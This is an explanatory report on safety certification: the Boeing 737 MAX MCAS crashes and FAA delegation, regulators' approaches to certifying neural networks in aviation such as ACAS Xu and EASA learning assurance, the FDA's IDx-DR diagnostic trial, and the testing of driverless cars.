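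Most of the evidence comes from two documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is harsher on both Boeing and the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but they relied heavily on Boeing's own emails and records.

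### What MCAS did

The MAX is an updated version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous version and sit higher and further forward. These engines made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow in sharp manoeuvres and close to a stall, when the wings begin to lose lift (FAA, 2020). Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which made the column feel heavier by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended to drop.

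MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The aircraft has a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. The original version worked as follows:

1. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed.
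2. If a pilot moved the stabilizer with the electric switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped, then reset itself when the pilot released the switch.
3. Five seconds later, if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again by the full amount, however far it had already gone.

If a sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS could repeat its movements of the stabilizer indefinitely. If the pilots undid only part of each movement, the stabilizer would eventually tilt so far that they could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column. The pilots could disable the stabilizer's motor, and MCAS with it, using two cutout switches, but they first had to work out what was wrong, and their manual did not mention MCAS.

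### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia installed a refurbished sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next morning, Lion Air flight 610 took off with the same sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing 189 people.

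On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for unwanted stabilizer movements. It had concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could handle the failure, based on the flight before the crash. That flight was weak evidence, because a third pilot had helped the crew.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed after six minutes, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

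### How the safety assessment passed

Boeing had to grade the severity of a false MCAS activation, and the grade determined how often one was allowed to occur. Satcom.guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) cites the Lion Air accident report for a grade of "major", while the JATR team refers to a "hazardous" condition. A Boeing presentation copied on a pilots' forum, *From Boeing presentation to Congressional Hearing page 16 of 45*, grades a false activation as major in the normal flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres in routine flying) and hazardous in a wider range that aircraft seldom enter.

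The limit is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major condition and 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one. For the hazardous case, Boeing multiplied the malfunction rate by the chance that the aircraft would be outside its normal range at the time, which it took to be 1 in 1,000. A malfunction rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour was then enough to meet the hazardous limit, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. The major case required a lower malfunction rate, so MCAS could malfunction at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and meet both limits.

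The JATR team objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this kind of calculation. Without that figure, the limit would have been 10⁻⁷, a hundred times stricter. If Boeing had classified a false activation as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10⁻⁹. More importantly, the rules would have prohibited any design in which one failed sensor could cause a false activation.

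The lower grades depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the problem within one second and respond correctly three seconds later. In those four seconds, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, which the pilots could easily overcome. The four seconds came from FAA guidance on how long test pilots should wait before correcting a fault they know is coming. The JATR team found no studies to support the figure. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected.

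Boeing had contrary evidence from November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". According to the House committee, Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

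The accident crews also faced several warnings at once, and the NTSB found that they did not respond as Boeing's hazard assessments had assumed. The NTSB's safety recommendation report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), examines how multiple alerts affect pilots. FAA guidance let manufacturers rely on assumptions about pilot responses without clear instructions to consider several alerts together.

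If MCAS malfunctions once in 100,000 hours, crews must fail to recover from no more than one in 10,000 malfunctions to keep crashes within the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. On the three flights described above, crews failed twice and succeeded once with a third pilot's help. Three flights are a tiny sample, but two failures among them make a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 very implausible.

At the permitted rate, a fleet of 300 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have about nine malfunctions a year, so Boeing should have expected ordinary crews to face them. Some commentators blamed the crews or the airlines for the crashes. Lion Air's maintenance did contribute to the first crash, but both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours.

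### How MCAS grew during development

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably close to a stall at low speed, and extended MCAS to cover this. The tail has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move the stabilizer further. The House committee's documents show how Boeing staff handled MCAS as it developed:

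| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | Boeing staff agree to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training |
| December 2015 | A Boeing employee who represents the FAA asks whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS |
| 30 March 2016 | Boeing managers approve the more powerful low-speed version; hours later, the FAA agrees to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the change |
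| June 2016 | After a test flight, Boeing staff raise concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, which colleagues discount |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft |

Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short. Southwest Airlines had ordered 200 MAXs, and Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous version.

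Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which applied only at high speed. Revision D extended MCAS to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The JATR team found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to update the assessment. It also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would return the stabilizer to its proper position after each.

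Boeing's analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. It considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But with MCAS, a false reading from one sensor was dangerous even if the other sensor worked.

The rules for updated aircraft made this easy to miss. A manufacturer has to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The sensors were unchanged from the previous 737, so reviewing the changes did not lead anyone to ask what would happen if the sensors fed false data to the new function. The JATR team concluded that Boeing had never assessed MCAS as a complete function. The analysis was scattered across several documents, some reusing material from the older aircraft.

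Bloomfield and Rushby class these crashes as failures of requirements. That is broadly right, but Boeing had written a requirement that MCAS should "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". The detailed design violated this requirement, and nobody tested the design with ordinary crews in realistic conditions.

### How delegation works

The FAA has delegated checking work to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years. Under its current programme, fully introduced in 2009, a large manufacturer runs a unit of its own staff who act for the FAA. They check designs and test results against the regulations and can approve many of them. The FAA supervises the unit and issues the design certificate. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to government auditors quoted by the House committee.

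The programme is supposed to free the FAA's specialists to examine new or safety-critical features. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The later delegations included safety documents related to MCAS.

The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's descriptions of features to decide which ones to examine itself. Boeing presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system and did not classify it as safety-critical, so it attracted little attention. The JATR team says the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but the information reached separate groups in fragments. Even the certification documents would not have shown FAA engineers which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The team believes more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

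The FAA also had too few people. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 staff, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. Those engineers covered five aircraft programmes, and some had little experience.

Boeing's unit was also under pressure from the company. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The JATR team found signs of such pressure too. Boeing's procedures told unit members to try to resolve problems internally before involving FAA specialists, and to give the unit a summary of any technical conversation with the FAA.

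The committee lists four cases in which Boeing's representatives failed to look after the FAA's interests. In one, at least four of them knew about the ten-second simulator result and did not pass it on. Some of these cases did not break FAA rules, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough.

### The arguments over delegation

The main argument for delegation is that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft far better than an outsider could, and the FAA would have to hire many specialists to replace them. Most aviation authorities delegate for the same reason. The JATR team, which included nine of them, concluded that with adequate involvement and oversight by the FAA, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety".

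The safety record gives delegation some support. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death, even though manufacturers did most of the certification work. But that figure excludes the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in an aircraft the FAA had certified.

The case against delegation is that the people checking the design depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers. They may be technically independent of the designers, but they have no financial independence and very little managerial independence. Delegation also works worst for new features, because the regulator has to understand a feature before it can judge whether to delegate the checking.

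Keeping the work at the FAA does not guarantee sound decisions either. In February 2019, FAA specialists rejected Boeing's removal of a lightning protection feature from the wings of the 787, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. The four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer might well have accepted it for MCAS. The JATR team's conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on adequate oversight, which 24 engineers could hardly provide for all of Boeing's airliners.

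### The technical repairs

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. This time it delegated none of the compliance decisions on the redesigned MCAS. More than 40 of its staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review, roughly 30 years of work for one person. The main changes were:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
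- It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold.
- It always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose with the column alone.
- Pilots have new procedures and training that cover MCAS and sensor failures.

With two sensors, the computer can detect that one is wrong but not which one. That is acceptable because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, which matters only in unusual manoeuvres.

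Boeing also repaired a warning that alerts pilots when the two sensors disagree. Every MAX was supposed to have it, but a software mistake had linked it to an optional display, so more than 80% of the aircraft had no working warning. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to wait until 2020 to correct it. Lion Air's manual described the warning as if it worked.

Boeing finally assessed MCAS and the system around it as a whole, and found problems that had played no part in the crashes. In one very unlikely case, a fault in a flight control computer could move the stabilizer, and safety would again depend on how quickly the pilots reacted. Boeing changed the two computers so that they monitor each other and can stop such a movement. It also found that some wiring did not meet the FAA's separation rules.

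A board of experts, some from other US government agencies, reviewed the changes. None of them had worked on the original certification. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the board accepted Boeing's final safety assessment, dated August 2020. The FAA and Boeing also tested the new design in simulators with crews from airlines that flew the MAX. These tests addressed the weakest part of the original assessment.

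### Changes to the law and to Boeing's powers

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS could. For critical design features, the FAA may not delegate compliance decisions until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA must also approve each member of a manufacturer's unit. Members have the right to contact the FAA directly, and the law prohibits supervisors from interfering with their work.

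These rules address most of the failures that the two investigations described, but the manufacturer still pays the unit's members. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs.

The FAA separately took over from Boeing the issuing of airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and in September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue them again in alternate weeks. The FAA had stepped in because of doubts about Boeing's manufacturing as well as its designs. Issuing the certificates itself would not have prevented the MAX crashes, because MCAS was part of the approved design.

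By autumn 2026, the FAA was under political pressure to certify aircraft faster. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy warned on 30 September that slow approvals could discourage investment and leave the United States behind China (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). The FAA had certified the MAX 7, a smaller version of the aircraft, only in August, after more than eight years.

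In June, the FAA proposed writing its most common exemptions and special conditions into the regulations, so that manufacturers would no longer have to negotiate them for each aircraft. This could save time without shortening the technical review. Delegating more or pressing engineers to finish sooner would be a riskier way to save time, since both contributed to the failure to examine MCAS properly. The comment period on the proposal closed on 24 September, and by 1 October the FAA had not announced a date for a final rule.

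## Learned software in aircraft

MCAS had written requirements, and engineers could check its behaviour against them. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, which means that much of the usual evidence for aircraft software does not exist for it. Regulators in Europe and the United States are working out what could replace that evidence, starting with functions whose failure would have limited consequences.

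### Why a neural network does not fit the process

A neural network is a large calculation built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the correct answers in a set of examples.

Under DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, reviewers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They can't do this with a neural network because nobody can interpret an individual weight, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, manufacturers that want to use learned software.

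Test coverage also loses its meaning. The code that runs a network is short and repetitive, and every input runs all of it, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make the network useless but leave the coverage at 100%.

In learned software, the training data contains the detail that reviewers would normally find in the requirements. To build a camera system that finds runways, a developer collects thousands of pictures in which people have marked the runway, rather than writing down what a runway looks like. These pictures act as part of the specification. A wrongly marked picture is like a wrong requirement, and if no picture shows a runway under snow, nothing specifies what the network should do when it sees one. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that the behaviour of such a model "cannot be separated from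 the data and learning process" behind it.

### ACAS Xu: replacing a table with networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones, one of a family that the FAA has been developing. At regular intervals it gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn. It has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

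The original design looks up a score for each advisory in precomputed tables and chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate the tables in about 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of separation, as *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains.

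Few learned systems are this easy to check, because the tables provide correct answers to compare with. A system that finds runways in pictures, for example, has no such table. But a network could match the tables on every input that testers try and still give wrong answers on inputs between them, so researchers looked for proofs.

### What the early proofs covered

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units in six layers. A unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Once an analyst knows which units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve easily. But 300 units with two states each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A tool called Reluplex avoids checking most of them by considering a unit's two states separately only when necessary.

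*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes how researchers took regions of the input space in which one advisory was correct and used Reluplex to search each region for any input that would produce a different one. They proved 177 regions safe. The proofs excluded every wrong advisory in 125 of these regions and only particular wrong advisories in the other 52.

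Such a proof is much stronger than a test because it covers every input in the region, including those nobody thought to try. But it does not cover inputs outside the region, and it concerns only one advisory at a time. Suppose a network advises a left turn, and a second later, after the turn has changed the aircraft's relative positions, it advises a right turn. Each advisory could be acceptable by itself while the drone weaves towards the intruder. To show that the two aircraft will not collide, analysts have to include how the aircraft move after each advisory. They call this closed-loop verification.

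In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer did this for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X and verified that both were safe. They built their own systems partly because some of the real ones were not publicly available.

The ACAS Xu networks did worse. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, rounded the inputs to a grid, so that the network gave a single advisory for each small cell of positions and headings. They then worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them, and found that some began with the aircraft safely apart. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. Although these assumptions would have weakened a finding that the networks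 were safe, they strengthen the finding that they were unsafe, since a real system has to cope with easy encounters as well as hard ones. The result applies to an early prototype of the networks, not to the tables.

The 2018 proofs were correct, but the properties they established were too narrow to rule out collisions. The accidents show the same gap between verification and validation. Even a closed-loop proof depends on its model of the sensors, the aircraft and the intruder's behaviour, and on the aircraft's computer running the same network that the analysts examined.

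### A defined domain and checked data

In its main guidance so far, *Concept Paper Issue 2* (March 2024), EASA asks the developer to define the conditions in which the learned part has to work, called its operational design domain. For a runway camera, these might include altitude, distance, time of day, weather and types of runway. The domain determines what data the developer must collect, and later lets the aircraft recognise when conditions fall outside it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied this approach to another collision-avoidance system compressed with neural networks, and produced a more detailed domain than earlier work on the same problem had.

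EASA then wants evidence about the data themselves:

- **Completeness.** The data must cover the whole domain. One method is to divide each condition into bands and count the examples in every combination of bands.
- **Representativeness.** The examples should occur in the same proportions as in real use, which is the operational profile requirement from statistical testing.
- **Accuracy.** The developer has to look for faulty sensors, biased selection and wrong labels.
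- **Independence.** The test data must not share any examples with the training data. If the developer changes the network because of the test results, the test may need new data.

Completeness quickly becomes hard to show as the number of conditions grows. Five conditions with ten bands each have 100,000 combinations, and ten conditions have 10 billion. Completeness is even harder to show for pictures, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA concludes from its research project on the subject that developers must assess completeness case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgement.

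### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and the matching tests going up the right. Learned software needs an extra V for data and training, which makes a W. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), written with a company that develops such systems, shows the steps, which are roughly as follows:

1. Engineers derive the requirements for the learned part from those for the whole system.
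2. They collect, label and check the data.
3. They choose a type of network and a training method, and train the network.
4. They measure its performance on data it has not seen.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as well.
6. They verify the data and the training independently, then test the result against the original requirements.

Neural networks are usually trained on computers much more powerful than those in aircraft. Engineers may therefore store the weights less precisely or remove some of them, which can change the network's behaviour. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the second half of the W as implementation and verification on the actual hardware, where developers can still rely on DO-178C and its counterpart for electronics.

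EASA calls this body of work learning assurance. It aims to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new inputs and tolerates small disturbances. Like DO-178C, it relies on a careful process, but it has almost no record in airline service, whereas DO-178C and its earlier editions have been used for decades.

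There is also less guidance for the years after approval. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that advice on monitoring networks in service is still vague or left to developers and operators. Monitoring matters because an unchanged network can perform worse if its surroundings change, for example when airports adopt a new kind of runway lighting.

### How loose generalisation bounds are

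A network can score perfectly on its training data by memorising them. EASA therefore asks developers for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may perform in use than in training. If E_in is the error on the training data and E_out the expected error in operation, the gap is

G = |E_out − E_in|

A bound states that the gap is smaller than some tolerance ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ:

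P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

The probability is over the random sampling of the training data. If a developer collected many data sets of the same size and trained a network on each, the gap would exceed ε for less than a fraction δ of the networks.

EASA gives a classic example of such a bound:

G < √{[d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)] ÷ n}

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the type of model is. This dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the model can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers, using different weights for different patterns if needed. The bound is tighter with more data and looser with a more flexible model.

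A rough calculation shows how loose the bound is. If its units are spread evenly over the six layers, one ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. Suppose a network of that size answers a yes-or-no question, and assume, generously, that d is also only 13,000. With a million training examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.26, so a network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong on 26% of new inputs. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.6 billion examples. Networks that process camera images usually have far more weights. EASA accepts that the bounds for large models are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

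Developers can get much better bounds from a separate test set, because these bounds don't depend on how flexible the model is. By a standard inequality, about 26,500 independent examples are enough to measure the error rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. If the network makes no mistakes on about 460,000 examples, developers can rule out an error rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence. At ten inputs a second, that rate could still mean an error about every three hours, although most single errors might be harmless.

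Neither kind of bound removes the limits of statistical testing. Both assume that the examples come from the same mix of conditions as real use. They also limit only the average error, so the network could be wrong every time in a rare but dangerous situation.

### A monitor that can take over

Developers can also surround the network with conventional software. A monitor checks the network's inputs and outputs and switches to a simpler backup if something is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents safety nets of this general kind as a way to certify neural networks.

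For ACAS Xu, a monitor could calculate whether the advised turn would bring the aircraft too close to another within the next several seconds. Another option would be to keep the original tables for regions where nobody has proved the networks safe, and to use them whenever the aircraft enters such a region. This would save less memory but make good use of partial proofs like those from 2018.

As in Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel argument, the network can be complex and imperfect if the monitor is simple enough that it probably has no faults. A common cause, such as a false position reading, could still cause errors in both the network and the monitor.

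A monitor works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A program can easily check that a recommended cruising altitude is within the aircraft's limits. Networks are used to find the runway in a picture because conventional programs that do this are hard to write, so a conventional program that checks the network's answer is much harder to write too. The monitor could instead compare the network's answer with satellite navigation and make the aircraft abandon the landing if they disagree. Abandoning the landing is safe if the aircraft has enough fuel and height, but a monitor that triggered it often would make the system useless.

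In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes assign a lower design assurance level to a part if another part protects against its failure. EASA's 2024 guidance does not allow such reductions inside the learned component, so adding a monitor does not make the network easier to certify.

### Where the rules stand

Neither EASA's guidance nor the planned international standard covers learned software at design assurance levels A or B, the two strictest.

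| Guidance | Highest level | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper of 2024 | C with labelled examples, D without labels | Finished before the system enters service |
| Draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 | C | Labelled examples only, finished before service |
| FAA agreements for individual projects | Low levels first, such as D | Finished before service, for initial approvals |

A function that could steer a drone into an airliner would probably need a stricter level than C, so this guidance would not yet cover the ACAS Xu networks. At levels C and D, DO-178C lets the developer's own staff do most of the checking.

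The joint standard comes from SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics. In 2019 they formed a committee that includes regulators. A first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting. The committee then planned to publish in June 2026 but missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting documents should follow in June 2027.

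Publishing the standard will not settle every disagreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks it focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for measurable properties, such as expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. This concern is reasonable because nobody has shown that following the W-shaped process produces safe networks. But measurements can support only modest claims, so higher assurance levels would need more evidence than the FAA's list provides.

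The FAA has meanwhile worked project by project. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D because the pilot makes the decision, so a wrong recommendation has little effect. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on how to show that the network complies with the regulations. The agreement shows that the existing rules can accommodate a simple learned function with a pilot in charge.

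In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general rules that would also apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. The comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A further proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which covers systems that learn by trial and error and operations with no human present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft, reports that the assurance level could drop by one for systems that demonstrably make flying safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. According to the essay, the draft would allow large language models under strict limits on criticality, but EASA writes that artificial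 general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

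## Learned systems judged by measured performance: an eye-disease test and driverless cars

EASA mostly examines how developers collect their data and train their networks. The FDA could rely much more on measured performance when it authorised the eye-disease test IDx-DR in April 2018, because the manufacturer had run a trial against thresholds fixed in advance. By contrast, companies in the United States put driverless cars on public roads without having to show any particular crash rate, and most of the evidence about the cars' safety has come from that use.

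### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, which is called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The company IDx wanted ordinary clinics to do the screening. A member of staff photographs each eye twice, and the company's software, IDx-DR, reports within seconds whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist. IDx-DR was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor reviewing the images.

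A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it detects, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Before the trial, IDx discussed its goals with the FDA and set them at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that between January and July 2017, ten primary care clinics across the United States enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and got four hours of training.

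The correct answers came from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded images for trials of eye treatments. After the IDx-DR test, a certified photographer took stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the test's own images, then took a scan to measure the retina's thickness. Three experienced readers graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

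IDx paid for the study, and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, led it. Two contractors were meant to limit the company's influence, though neither was financially independent of it. One locked the software before the trial so that IDx could not adjust it, and held the results so that IDx could not look at them early. The other monitored the clinics and managed the data.

| Measure | Goal | Level the trial had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
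|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | Below 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | Below 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The formal test was easier to pass than the goals suggest. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each with 97.5% confidence, and it did. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the software exceeded its goals, and both measured results did. But the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% goal.

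These figures cover the 819 participants who had both a software result and a reference grade. The software could not give a result for 33 others because of poor image quality, and another 40 had no complete reference grade. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the level the trial had to rule out.

### Why a test that misses one case in eight was acceptable

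IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 participants who had the disease. That is a probability of failure on demand of about 0.13, too high even for the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. The FDA accepted this miss rate because a missed case of retinopathy is rarely urgent. The agency reasoned in its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, that the disease progresses slowly and that later screenings would give more chances to find it.

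Later screenings help mainly because the disease gets easier to detect as it advances. In a separate study, operators tested 24 people ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result every time, so repeating the test soon after the software misses the disease would probably give the same wrong result. But the software detected all 16 participants with the most advanced form of retinopathy, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed that they needed immediate attention.

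Eye specialists, the alternative to the test, also missed many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which specialists examining patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same kind of reference standard. Many of the patients IDx intended the test for were not seeing a specialist at all.

### What the trial added to laboratory tests

An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the difference. In the laboratory study, the experts had graded the same pictures that the software saw, so they could not find disease outside the frame. In the clinics, novices took the pictures and the participants were a less selected group, so the laboratory test did not match the operational profile.

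The trial's participants differed from the patients some clinics might test. To get enough cases of retinopathy, IDx recruited some people because they had high blood sugar, and 24% of the participants analysed had the disease. Of the people the software flagged, 73% had it. In a population where only 10% have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about half of the people flagged did not have it.

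Fixing the thresholds beforehand matters because chance can make a weak test look good. A test with a true sensitivity of 80% has about a 3% chance of scoring at least 85% on 198 patients with the disease. If a company tried 20 versions of a test, all with that true sensitivity and each on a new group of patients, and published only the best result, that result would have a nearly even chance of being at least 85%.

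A company that sees the results first can also move the cut-off at which the software reports disease. A lower cut-off catches more cases but raises more false alarms, so the company could adjust it until both measures looked acceptable. IDx had to choose its cut-off, its method of analysis and its definition of success before anyone saw the results.

### Updating an approved model

The trial tested one locked version of the software. US rules require a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For IDx-DR, the FDA also required a written protocol that specified how large a change would trigger a new application.

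In 2022, the FDA cleared version 2.3 after the company ran it on data from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports a sensitivity of 87.7% (interval 82.2–92.0%) and a specificity of 90.1% (87.4–92.3%). Reusing the data is cheap and makes versions easy to compare. But if developers learn which cases the software gets wrong, they can raise its score on those patients without making it more accurate for anyone else.

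Changing the camera required more testing. The new version uses a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one lower-contrast picture per eye. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the company ran a new study of this version at eight clinics in 2023 and publicly registered the study plan. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar evaluation of a competitor's test, in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients.

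Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, assesses their risks, and states how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer needs no new application for updates that stay within it. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

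For example, a company might plan to retrain its software on pictures from more clinics and promise to release the update only if sensitivity stays above a stated level on new test data. Adding a second disease would normally need a new application. This approach keeps the main strength of the IDx-DR trial, which is that the threshold is set before the result is known. However, the manufacturer runs the test and decides whether the update has passed, so the FDA is delegating part of the check.

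### How many miles a driverless car would need

A trial with 198 positive cases can support a claim of around 85% sensitivity. Fatal car crashes are so rare that a comparable test of driverless cars requires a great deal of driving. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula for testing without failures, a driverless car would have to travel 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

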